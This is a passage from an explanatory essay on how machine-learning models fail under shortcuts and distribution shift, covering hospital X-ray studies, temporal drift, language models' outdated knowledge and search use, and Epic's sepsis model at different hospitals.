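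This differs from the problem with the inked lesions, where the best-scoring model has to use the shortcut, so every copy would have the same fault. An underspecified process may well be able to produce a model that scores just as high and also works elsewhere, but the developers can't identify it from the test. The equally accurate models make up the Rashomon set, in which Rudin hopes to find a simple one.

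Simplicity alone doesn't solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, and the models differed only in which variant they used from each such cluster. All did about equally well on British test subjects. Their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds, and a model's rank on the British test barely predicted its rank on the other test (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

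### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a network can gain by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

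Those percentages partly reflect how the hospitals worked. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana images were of outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports was also more liberal, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility.

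A difference this large changes what the same finding means. The rule for updating a probability is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from how common the disease is, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a cloudy patch on the lung has a likelihood ratio of 5.

- **Mount Sinai:** the prior odds are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. Multiplying by 5 gives 2.6, which is a probability of 2.6/3.6, or 72%.
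- **NIH:** the prior odds are 0.012/0.988, or 0.012. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.061, which is a probability of 0.061/1.061, or 6%.

Both answers are correct, so a model that can tell the hospitals apart will make smaller errors on average if it takes the hospital into account, and training will push it to do so.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right was a strong clue, but the network could also identify the hospital system without it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

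The hospital's name alone is also a good predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues ranked the NIH and Mount Sinai test images by hospital, ignoring what was in them, and got an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is this high because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. In a random pair of one pneumonia image and one other image, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time. Both are from the same hospital about 25% of the time, which counts as half right, so the AUC is roughly 73% plus half of 25%, or 0.86.

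The researchers then trained networks to detect pneumonia, using images from one hospital or both, and obtained these AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high score of 0.931 when tested on patients from both together, but within either hospital it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals, which doesn't help a doctor who works in one of them.

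The pooled network's AUC fell to 0.815 in Indiana. This was still higher than the other two networks' AUCs there, so pooling the data may not have made the network worse, but it did make the internal test greatly overestimate how well the network would perform elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, and the pooled network's true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89.

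### Changing only the prevalence

Hospitals differ in many ways besides how common pneumonia is. To isolate that difference, Zech and colleagues drew five new groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC in Indiana |
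|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict it, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the network did on the internal test and the wider the gap between that score and its score in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the difference in rates was the only thing the researchers deliberately changed.

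A network that recognises hospitals can misrank patients at a third hospital if some of their images happen to look more like Mount Sinai's than others do. For example, an Indiana patient with fairly clear lungs (a likelihood ratio of 0.5) might have an X-ray that resembles one from Mount Sinai. Starting from Mount Sinai's prior odds, the network would give a 21% chance of pneumonia. If another Indiana patient has the cloudy patch but an X-ray that resembles one from NIH, the network would give 6%, ranking this patient below the one with clearer lungs.

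Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another of Zech and colleagues' networks told Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the portable X-rays from the inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the images.

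They also describe a shortcut that could work in nearly every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A network that looks for the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and then miss the collapsed lungs of patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and do not yet have a tube. As with the asthma patients, the records show the effects of earlier treatment.

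### COVID-19: when each label has its own source

Even in the most lopsided of those groups, a few pneumonia cases came from the hospital where pneumonia was rare. But in many early datasets for detecting COVID-19, all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections predicted the disease perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Their negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech's team had used. Their networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

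The team also tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that the network's complexity wasn't the cause. The two datasets might have defined COVID-19 differently, since people are more likely to publish an X-ray that shows obvious disease, so the team tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained. Performance dropped by a similar amount when the team trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. However, the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from just one, and they covered different periods.

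To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their original value for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as much effect. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network could respond to such details but not how strongly it responded on average.

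External validation had exposed the networks' reliance on shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it will not always do so. For example, men might make up a larger share of COVID-19 patients than of other patients at both the old hospital and the new one. A network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray would then do better than guessing at both, even if it could not detect diseased lungs. The team showed that networks could recognise sex in images from new hospitals, as well as whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from the front or the back. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, since some of the half that survived external validation probably depended on shortcuts too.

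Few patients are likely to have been harmed. According to the Allen School, the University of Washington department where the team worked, DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had a laboratory test. Janizek said in an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that better data had made a big difference to performance, while new network designs had made little.

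*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports Janizek's view of the data. It used networks that each look for one specific shortcut, and found that image sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular dataset that computer scientists assembled. It found neither shortcut in three datasets that medical professionals curated, though those may contain other shortcuts that it didn't look for.

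### Beer, beans and knees

A network can also predict things that its images should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the networks' accuracy as moderate.

Eating beans is not thought to leave a mark on the knee. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports the researchers' explanation that the networks used information such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinic. For example, if 60% of patients avoid beer at one clinic and 40% do at another, a network that recognises the clinic can be right 60% of the time without any information about a patient's diet.

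The networks could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray. When the researchers stopped them from using one clue, the networks switched to another that they had not been using, so blocking the clues one by one brought little improvement. Geirhos and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a recruitment tool developed by Amazon. The tool had learned to prefer men, and removing applicants' names did not help because it could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

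### Naming the dataset

Everyday photographs can also be traced to the collection they came from, though hospital images may be unusually easy to trace because hospitals have distinctive machines and routines. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros invented a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program sees one image and identifies which of several well-known research datasets it came from. Their program did far better than guessing. They also found that a model trained on one dataset to recognise objects such as cars often did poorly on the others.

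Researchers spent the following decade building much larger and more varied datasets, partly in response. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three collections, each containing between 12 million and a billion images from the internet. Guessing at random which collection an image came from would be right 33.3% of the time. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A neural network scored 84.7%, and one with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%.

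Liu and He tested the network on new images, so it could not have succeeded simply by memorising its examples. They also split a single dataset at random into three and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorise the training images if there were few enough of them, but on new images it did no better than guessing. Training on more images from the real datasets made the network better at identifying which dataset a new image came from, because a larger sample made the differences between datasets easier to learn.

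Liu and He thought the network was mostly recognising what the pictures showed. They blurred the images, added noise and altered the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that it was mostly recognising the original size of the image files. Developers resize all images to one size before training, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Networks given only these traces named the dataset with 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than networks given the pictures. Resizing every image twice, which disrupts the traces, lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. When given meaningless computer-generated textures, the networks assigned most of the small ones to the dataset where small images are common.

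That is strong evidence that file size matters a great deal. Saleknia and Sabokrou also conclude that the datasets hardly differ in content, because a program that sorted the images into three groups by content, without seeing dataset labels, matched the datasets only 47% of the time. This evidence is less convincing, because such a program might well separate animals from buildings, and every dataset has both. When they trained a simple classifier on the same content features with the dataset labels, it identified the right dataset 67% of the time.

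Traces of file size are at least as worrying as differences in content for someone who relies on a model, because nobody would think to look for them. They may also spread to other models, because developers use collections like these for pretraining, in which a network learns general visual features before other developers adapt it to their own tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in a pretrained medical model can pass to many of the systems built on it, whose developers may never have seen the original data.

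## What goes wrong as time passes?

Training data come from a particular time as well as a particular place. The knee X-ray networks could even learn to predict the year an image was taken. A model that learns from one period's records also learns that period's hairstyles, billing rules and software. Held-out cases come from the same years as the training data, so researchers have to test the model on later cases to find out how much this will hurt its performance.

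### Measuring drift

A drift matrix organises these tests. Researchers divide the data into periods, train a model on everything up to each period, and test every model on every period. The entry in row i and column j is:

M(i, j) = score of the model trained up to period i when tested on period j

Here is a small example with invented accuracies:

| | Tested on 2010 | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
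|---|---|---|---|
| Trained up to 2010 | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Trained up to 2015 | 88% | 91% | 84% |
| Trained up to 2020 | 87% | 90% | 92% |

The diagonal holds the ordinary held-out results, which average 91%. The three cells to its right hold the results of tests on later data, which average 80%, a decay of 11 percentage points.

Decay can mislead because it compares scores on different test cases. The 2010 model's score falls from 90% to 74%, but the 2020 cases may just have been harder. Comparing scores down a column settles this, since all the models there are tested on the same cases. The newest model scores 92% on the 2020 cases, so they were not too hard, and the 2010 model scored 18 points lower because it lacked the newer data.

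### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, built drift matrices for three tasks. The first was to tell male from female students in 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. Twelve of their 21 models learned only from the portraits. The other nine were encoders pretrained on large image collections. The researchers froze these encoders and trained only a new final layer.

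These four models show the range of results. The last column is calculated from the others, taking guessing as 50%.

| Model | Accuracy in its own period | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of its lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L (convolutional network) | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen encoder) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen encoder) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
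| MLP-S (simple network that ignores image layout) | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |

The convolutional networks did best in their own period and were among the models that lost the most points afterwards. The frozen encoders lost 8 to 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that best separate the classes in one period are also the most specific to it and the first to lose their meaning.

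The convolutional networks were still the most accurate on later years, so the frozen encoders aren't a better choice for this task. A model that starts near 50% also has little accuracy to lose. DINOv3-S lost half of its small lead over guessing, while CNN-L lost a third of its large one. But someone who saw CNN-L's test score would expect about 93% accuracy on later years and get 79%.

The pattern also depends on the cutoff. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost an average of 21.4 points and the convolutional networks lost 16.7. Among models trained up to 1978, every family did better on later years than on 1978. The models could not have improved after training, so the 1978 portraits must have been unusually hard, perhaps because many young men had long hair.

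Hairstyles, clothing and photographic quality all changed over the century, which is a change in P(X). Long hair also became weaker evidence that a student was female, which is a change in P(Y|X). P(Y) hardly changed, because the portraits include similar numbers of each sex throughout.

Holzinger and Colletti also mapped the pixels that most affected the output. These were scattered over the cheeks and mouth in a convolutional network trained on data up to 1950, but concentrated at the eyes in one trained on data up to 1970. An explanation of one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next. The maps don't show which details around the eyes mattered, so they only partly support the conclusion about period-specific features.

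The second task was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. The score is the average squared error, with each star level counting equally. Recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, lost accuracy fastest. The one that was most accurate on reviews from its own period had an error of 0.680, which rose to 0.797 on later reviews. Its typical miss grew from about 0.82 stars to 0.89. The error of the steadiest frozen encoder, DeBERTa-v3, rose only from 0.806 to 0.849, but it was still less accurate than that recurrent network. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, however, recurrent networks did worse on later reviews than networks that ignore word order, with an average error of 1.101 compared with 0.993.

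On the third task, sorting abstracts from the preprint server arXiv into seven subjects, most models lost only 0.025 to 0.037 of an AUC that started well above 0.9. The mix of subjects (P(Y)) and the vocabulary (P(X)) shifted between 2000 and 2025, but a paper's topic remained easy to recognise. The two models that lost more were frozen encoders, and one of them, DeBERTa-v3, had been the steadiest model on the reviews. How well a model holds up over time therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

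The abstracts may also make ageing look slower than it is. Most of the text models were built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, so a classifier "trained up to 2005" relied on a network that had learned from text written years later.

### A thousand predictions from insurance claims

*Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) looked for drift in the records of over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The researchers chose 242 outcomes, such as a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or an abnormal blood test, and trained models to predict whether each would occur in the next three months. They treated each outcome in each year as a separate task, which gave 1,010 tasks from 2015 to 2020.

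They compared models down a column of the matrix. They counted a task as shifted if a model trained on the current year beat a model trained on the previous year, with both tested on the current year. The difference had to be statistically significant and greater than 0.01 in AUC.

By this standard, 98 tasks (9.7%) had shifted, 62 of them in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The other 912 showed no shift that met the test. This is reassuring about using a model for one more year, but it is weaker evidence about using one for five, because small yearly changes can add up.

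A shift can also affect some patients without showing up in the overall score. Ji and colleagues had a program search for the worst-affected subgroup in each task. They found an affected subgroup in 93.0% of tasks and confirmed these shifts on held-out patients. However, the program looked for patients on whom the old model did badly, and it could use the outcome itself to define the group. So although almost every task had some affected patients, many of those groups may matter little in practice.

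The usual method, which follows one model from year to year, flagged 72 tasks. By the stricter definition, 35 of these had not shifted, and the method missed 61 of the 98 that had. It flagged a blood-clotting test because the 2017 model did worse in 2018, but a model trained on 2018 data also did worse. It missed colonoscopies because the 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, although a model trained on 2020 data scored much higher still.

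Ji and colleagues describe several causes of drift:

- **Kidney tests.** Around 2018, laboratories changed the formula they used to estimate kidney function, and results from the new formula went under a different code. A 2017 model could correctly predict poor kidney function and still be marked wrong because the result appeared under the other code. This is label shift, since each code's frequency changed while patients' kidneys did not. Merging the six relevant codes into one outcome solved the problem, and the 2017 and 2018 models then both had an AUC of about 0.91 in 2018.
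- **The pandemic.** In 2020 people visited doctors less and used telemedicine more. Claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose, so the illness had probably not become rarer. Ji and colleagues classify this as a change in P(X), because the same state of health now left a different record.
- **Payment rules.** Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, stopped paying for inpatient consultations. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the share who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019. This is concept shift, since the same patient now had a different likely outcome.

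Someone who worked in billing would have known about the payment rule before it appeared in any data. The researchers could not correct for the last two kinds of shift without data from the new year.

### A hospital changes its software

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. The old system stored heart rate under code 211 and the new one under code 220045. To a model trained on the old records, these codes are unrelated columns, and after the switch the column it had learned to use was empty.

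Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect using records of 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. They trained models on the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would exceed three days. For each year tested, they retrained the models on all earlier years.

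A random forest's AUC dropped from its first test year by as much as 0.29 for predicting death and 0.10 for predicting long stays. Most of the models did not recover quickly, even though yearly retraining included some data from the new system. The researchers then grouped the 181 codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, putting both heart-rate codes together. This cut the largest drops to 0.06 for death and 0.03 for long stays.

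The switch was an extreme change in P(X), because the inputs moved to columns that had been empty before. Most of the model's apparent ageing came from this change in how the data were recorded. Patients and treatment seem to have changed much less in ways that mattered to the predictions. With the grouped codes, the random forest's AUC for predicting death averaged 0.85 across the test years, with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

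Researchers could not have measured this with the public version of these records, which shifts each patient's dates by a random amount into the 22nd century to protect privacy. Studies therefore usually mix all the years before splitting them into training and test sets, so the training set contains both codes for heart rate. With this kind of split, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the raw codes. When it was tested in the order in which events happened, its AUC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year.

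### What year is it for a language model?

People keep asking a language model the same questions after its training cutoff, but some of the correct answers change, which is called concept shift. The model's output also reflects an assumption about what year it is.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that year in two ways. One used verb tense. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probability that the next word was "was" or "were" with the probability of "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this for other years, and counted the first year in which the past tense was less likely as the model's current year. In 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

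The other way was to ask the model directly what year it was. Before fine-tuning, the answers varied with the wording of the question. Afterwards, the models that the researchers studied most closely consistently answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, a small model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

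The two measures, verb tense and stated year, usually agree but depend on different parts of the model's calculation. Van Adrichem and colleagues could change the verb tense by replacing one small component of the model's internal state at the position of the year. They found no location that controlled the stated year as consistently.

This matters because developers often put the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers took a small model fine-tuned with prompts of this kind and tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-27B did best, stating the right year 100% of the time and using matching tenses 53.3% of the time.

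Most of those years are much further from the cutoff than any user's date will be, so the everyday problem is probably smaller than 1.7% suggests. When told that the year was 2029, for example, the small model shifted its tenses to 2029. But a model that states the date correctly may still use language that fits an earlier year.

### Old answers that a date can correct

Some outdated answers come from models that have learned the newer fact. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another as a head of government, chief executive, sports coach or similar. They tested four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, looking for cases where a model preferred the old name when the question had no date but the new name when it included one.

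In those cases, starting the question with a date, as in "In 2024:", recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact worked only 15% to 42% of the time. The older name may have an advantage because it appears in more of the training text, but the study didn't test this directly.

The date is a partial remedy, because these cases are a small part of the problem. All four models preferred the older name in 53% to 54% of the full set. Llama-3.1-8B had the most confirmed cases, but they made up only about one in eight of the items where it preferred the older name. For most of the rest, there is no good evidence that the model could produce the newer name. The researchers scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the two names, but when the models wrote freely, no method produced the newer name consistently.

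A model's confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers are out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about officials, coaches, chairs and owners in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Methods based on uncertainty, consistency or signs of correctness had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.56 for detecting facts that had changed since the cutoff. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.80 to 0.93. The models can't have learned of changes that came after their training, so the classifier presumably detects signs that a change was likely.

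In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of its answers, this classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The classifier needs access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, but they can still put a date in every question. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding a date left 93% to 98% of the models' preferences unchanged where there was no conflict to correct.

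### How much search helps

Telling a model the date doesn't give it facts that were missing from its training data. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed after mid-February 2026, and stated the date in every prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23.3% of open questions right without search and 93.5% with its own web search. Open-weight models given a fixed set of search results got 86% to 95%. These percentages leave out replies in which the model declined to answer.

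Many of the remaining errors came from not opening the search results. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, Luna searched once and opened none of the 18 results. It replied that the claim was accurate and cited the company's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

Across all the models given the fixed results, 6.4% of answers based only on the short extracts in the results list were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This comparison doesn't prove that reading prevents errors, because harder questions might lead models to read less. A second experiment is better evidence. Gemma-4-31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

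Search helps much less with questions that require combining several sources. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on difficult questions about fast-changing subjects. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the best of them, from 48.6% to 70.1%. It raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy only from 15.3% to 17.4%, although the same model got 92% of Walters and colleagues' simpler questions right.

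To find out why the two leading models failed, Hu and colleagues reran them with only the pages that contained the answer. If a model then succeeded, they added the other search results back. In the most common failure, a model answered correctly from the right pages alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were present.

The newest page can still have the wrong answer. Suppose someone asks who has won the most Album of the Year awards, counting producers and engineers as well as performers. A page from early 2024 may be out of date, but a page from 2026 that names Taylor Swift may be based on a count of performers only. An unreliable site may also republish an old article under a new date.

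Old documents can make a model's answers worse. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B's answers to BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages, against both the 2019 answer key and current facts. Without the passages, the answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the key. With the passages, they matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts. A company that connects a chatbot to an archive of old policies could have the same problem.

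Tests of language models go out of date too. Jiang and colleagues examined five popular sets of factual questions and estimated that, by July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive answers in their keys were wrong. One key still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly said India would lose a mark. On one of the sets, GPT-4o-mini lost marks this way on 24% of the time-sensitive questions.

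## What goes wrong in a new place or setting?

Moving a model to another hospital or country can do as much damage as leaving it in place for years. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, treat the two as one problem and define a site as a location in time and space. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Adding a new hospital's records to the training data can restore a model's accuracy there, but the model may again do little better than guessing at a third hospital.

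### What differs between hospitals

Diet, exercise, genes and medication vary from place to place, so diseases do too. The people without the disease also vary, and this can change a model's AUC even though AUC does not depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. It ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above another seriously ill patient 75% of the time, and above someone with a minor complaint, such as a sprained ankle, 97% of the time. If 70% of a hospital's patients without sepsis have minor complaints, the AUC is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.90. At a specialist hospital where only 10% have minor complaints, the AUC is 0.77, even though the model is just as good at judging each kind of patient there.

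Hospitals also record the same things differently. Two hospitals may use the same coding system for laboratory tests but give equivalent tests different codes, according to Lasko and colleagues. A model then reads the wrong column for a result, as happened when the Boston hospital replaced its intensive-care software.

Local habits affect which test results exist. Doctors usually order a test because they suspect something, so the presence of a result is itself a clue. Suppose one hospital measures blood lactate only when a doctor suspects sepsis, and another measures it in everyone on arrival. A model from the first hospital may learn that having a lactate result is a bad sign, and it would overestimate the risk of every patient at the second. A powerful model can also learn to use the fact that a test took place at a weekend or that a particular doctor ordered it, much as the X-ray networks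 learned to recognise hospitals. Lasko and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why. But such clues can mean something different when the model is used elsewhere.

Hospitals and developers may also disagree about what counts as a case. Such a disagreement was a large part of the trouble with a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

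### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells medical records software to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly gives each patient a sepsis score between 0 and 100. The model was a logistic regression, so it was opaque because Epic owned it, not because it was large. Epic trained it on records from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

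*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first large independent test of the model to attract wide attention. It used data from Michigan Medicine, which had not supplied any of the training data. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63.

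With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709). It caught 843, so about one alert in eight was right. Only 183 of those cases involved a patient who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whom they were not already treating promptly.

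Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of a wrong analysis.

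Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same medical centre and calculated the model's AUC three times:

- Using every score up to the patient's discharge, it was 0.87.
- Using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- Using only scores from before clinicians gave any sign of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture or antibiotics, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

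In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had shown signs of suspecting it before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so many of its correct alerts were for patients who doctors already suspected had sepsis. Some of the drop in performance may instead have occurred because a patient's record contains less information early on.

The Michigan result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of location than it may appear, because a test with the same definition and timing might have produced a similar drop at the three organisations where Epic trained the model.

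### The same model at nine hospitals

A study that ran the model at nine hospitals in one network gives better evidence about place. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's results from the researchers. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where fewer than 5% did. A likely reason is that hospitals with more sepsis generally have sicker patients, and very ill patients without sepsis are hard to tell from those with it.

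Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two Michigan studies and got an average AUC of 0.65. Among Epic's other models, the end-of-life index averaged 0.76 at outside hospitals, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own tests. But the index for predicting that a patient will deteriorate averaged 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 in Epic's tests.

### Version 2

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each hospital can tune it on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. To compare the systems, the researchers found, for each one, the alert score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

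| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Median stay | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.9 days | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 1.25 days | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.2 days | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.2 days | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

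The new version beat the old one at every system. But the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, so its measured performance depended heavily on the test site. The alert score doesn't transfer either. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer.

The model also can't give some patients a usable score early on, and how many depends on each hospital's routine. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before they had a usable score, compared with 10% at Emory. The study left these patients out of its calculations. Every hospital system in the study had tuned the model, so the results can't show how well the model works without tuning.

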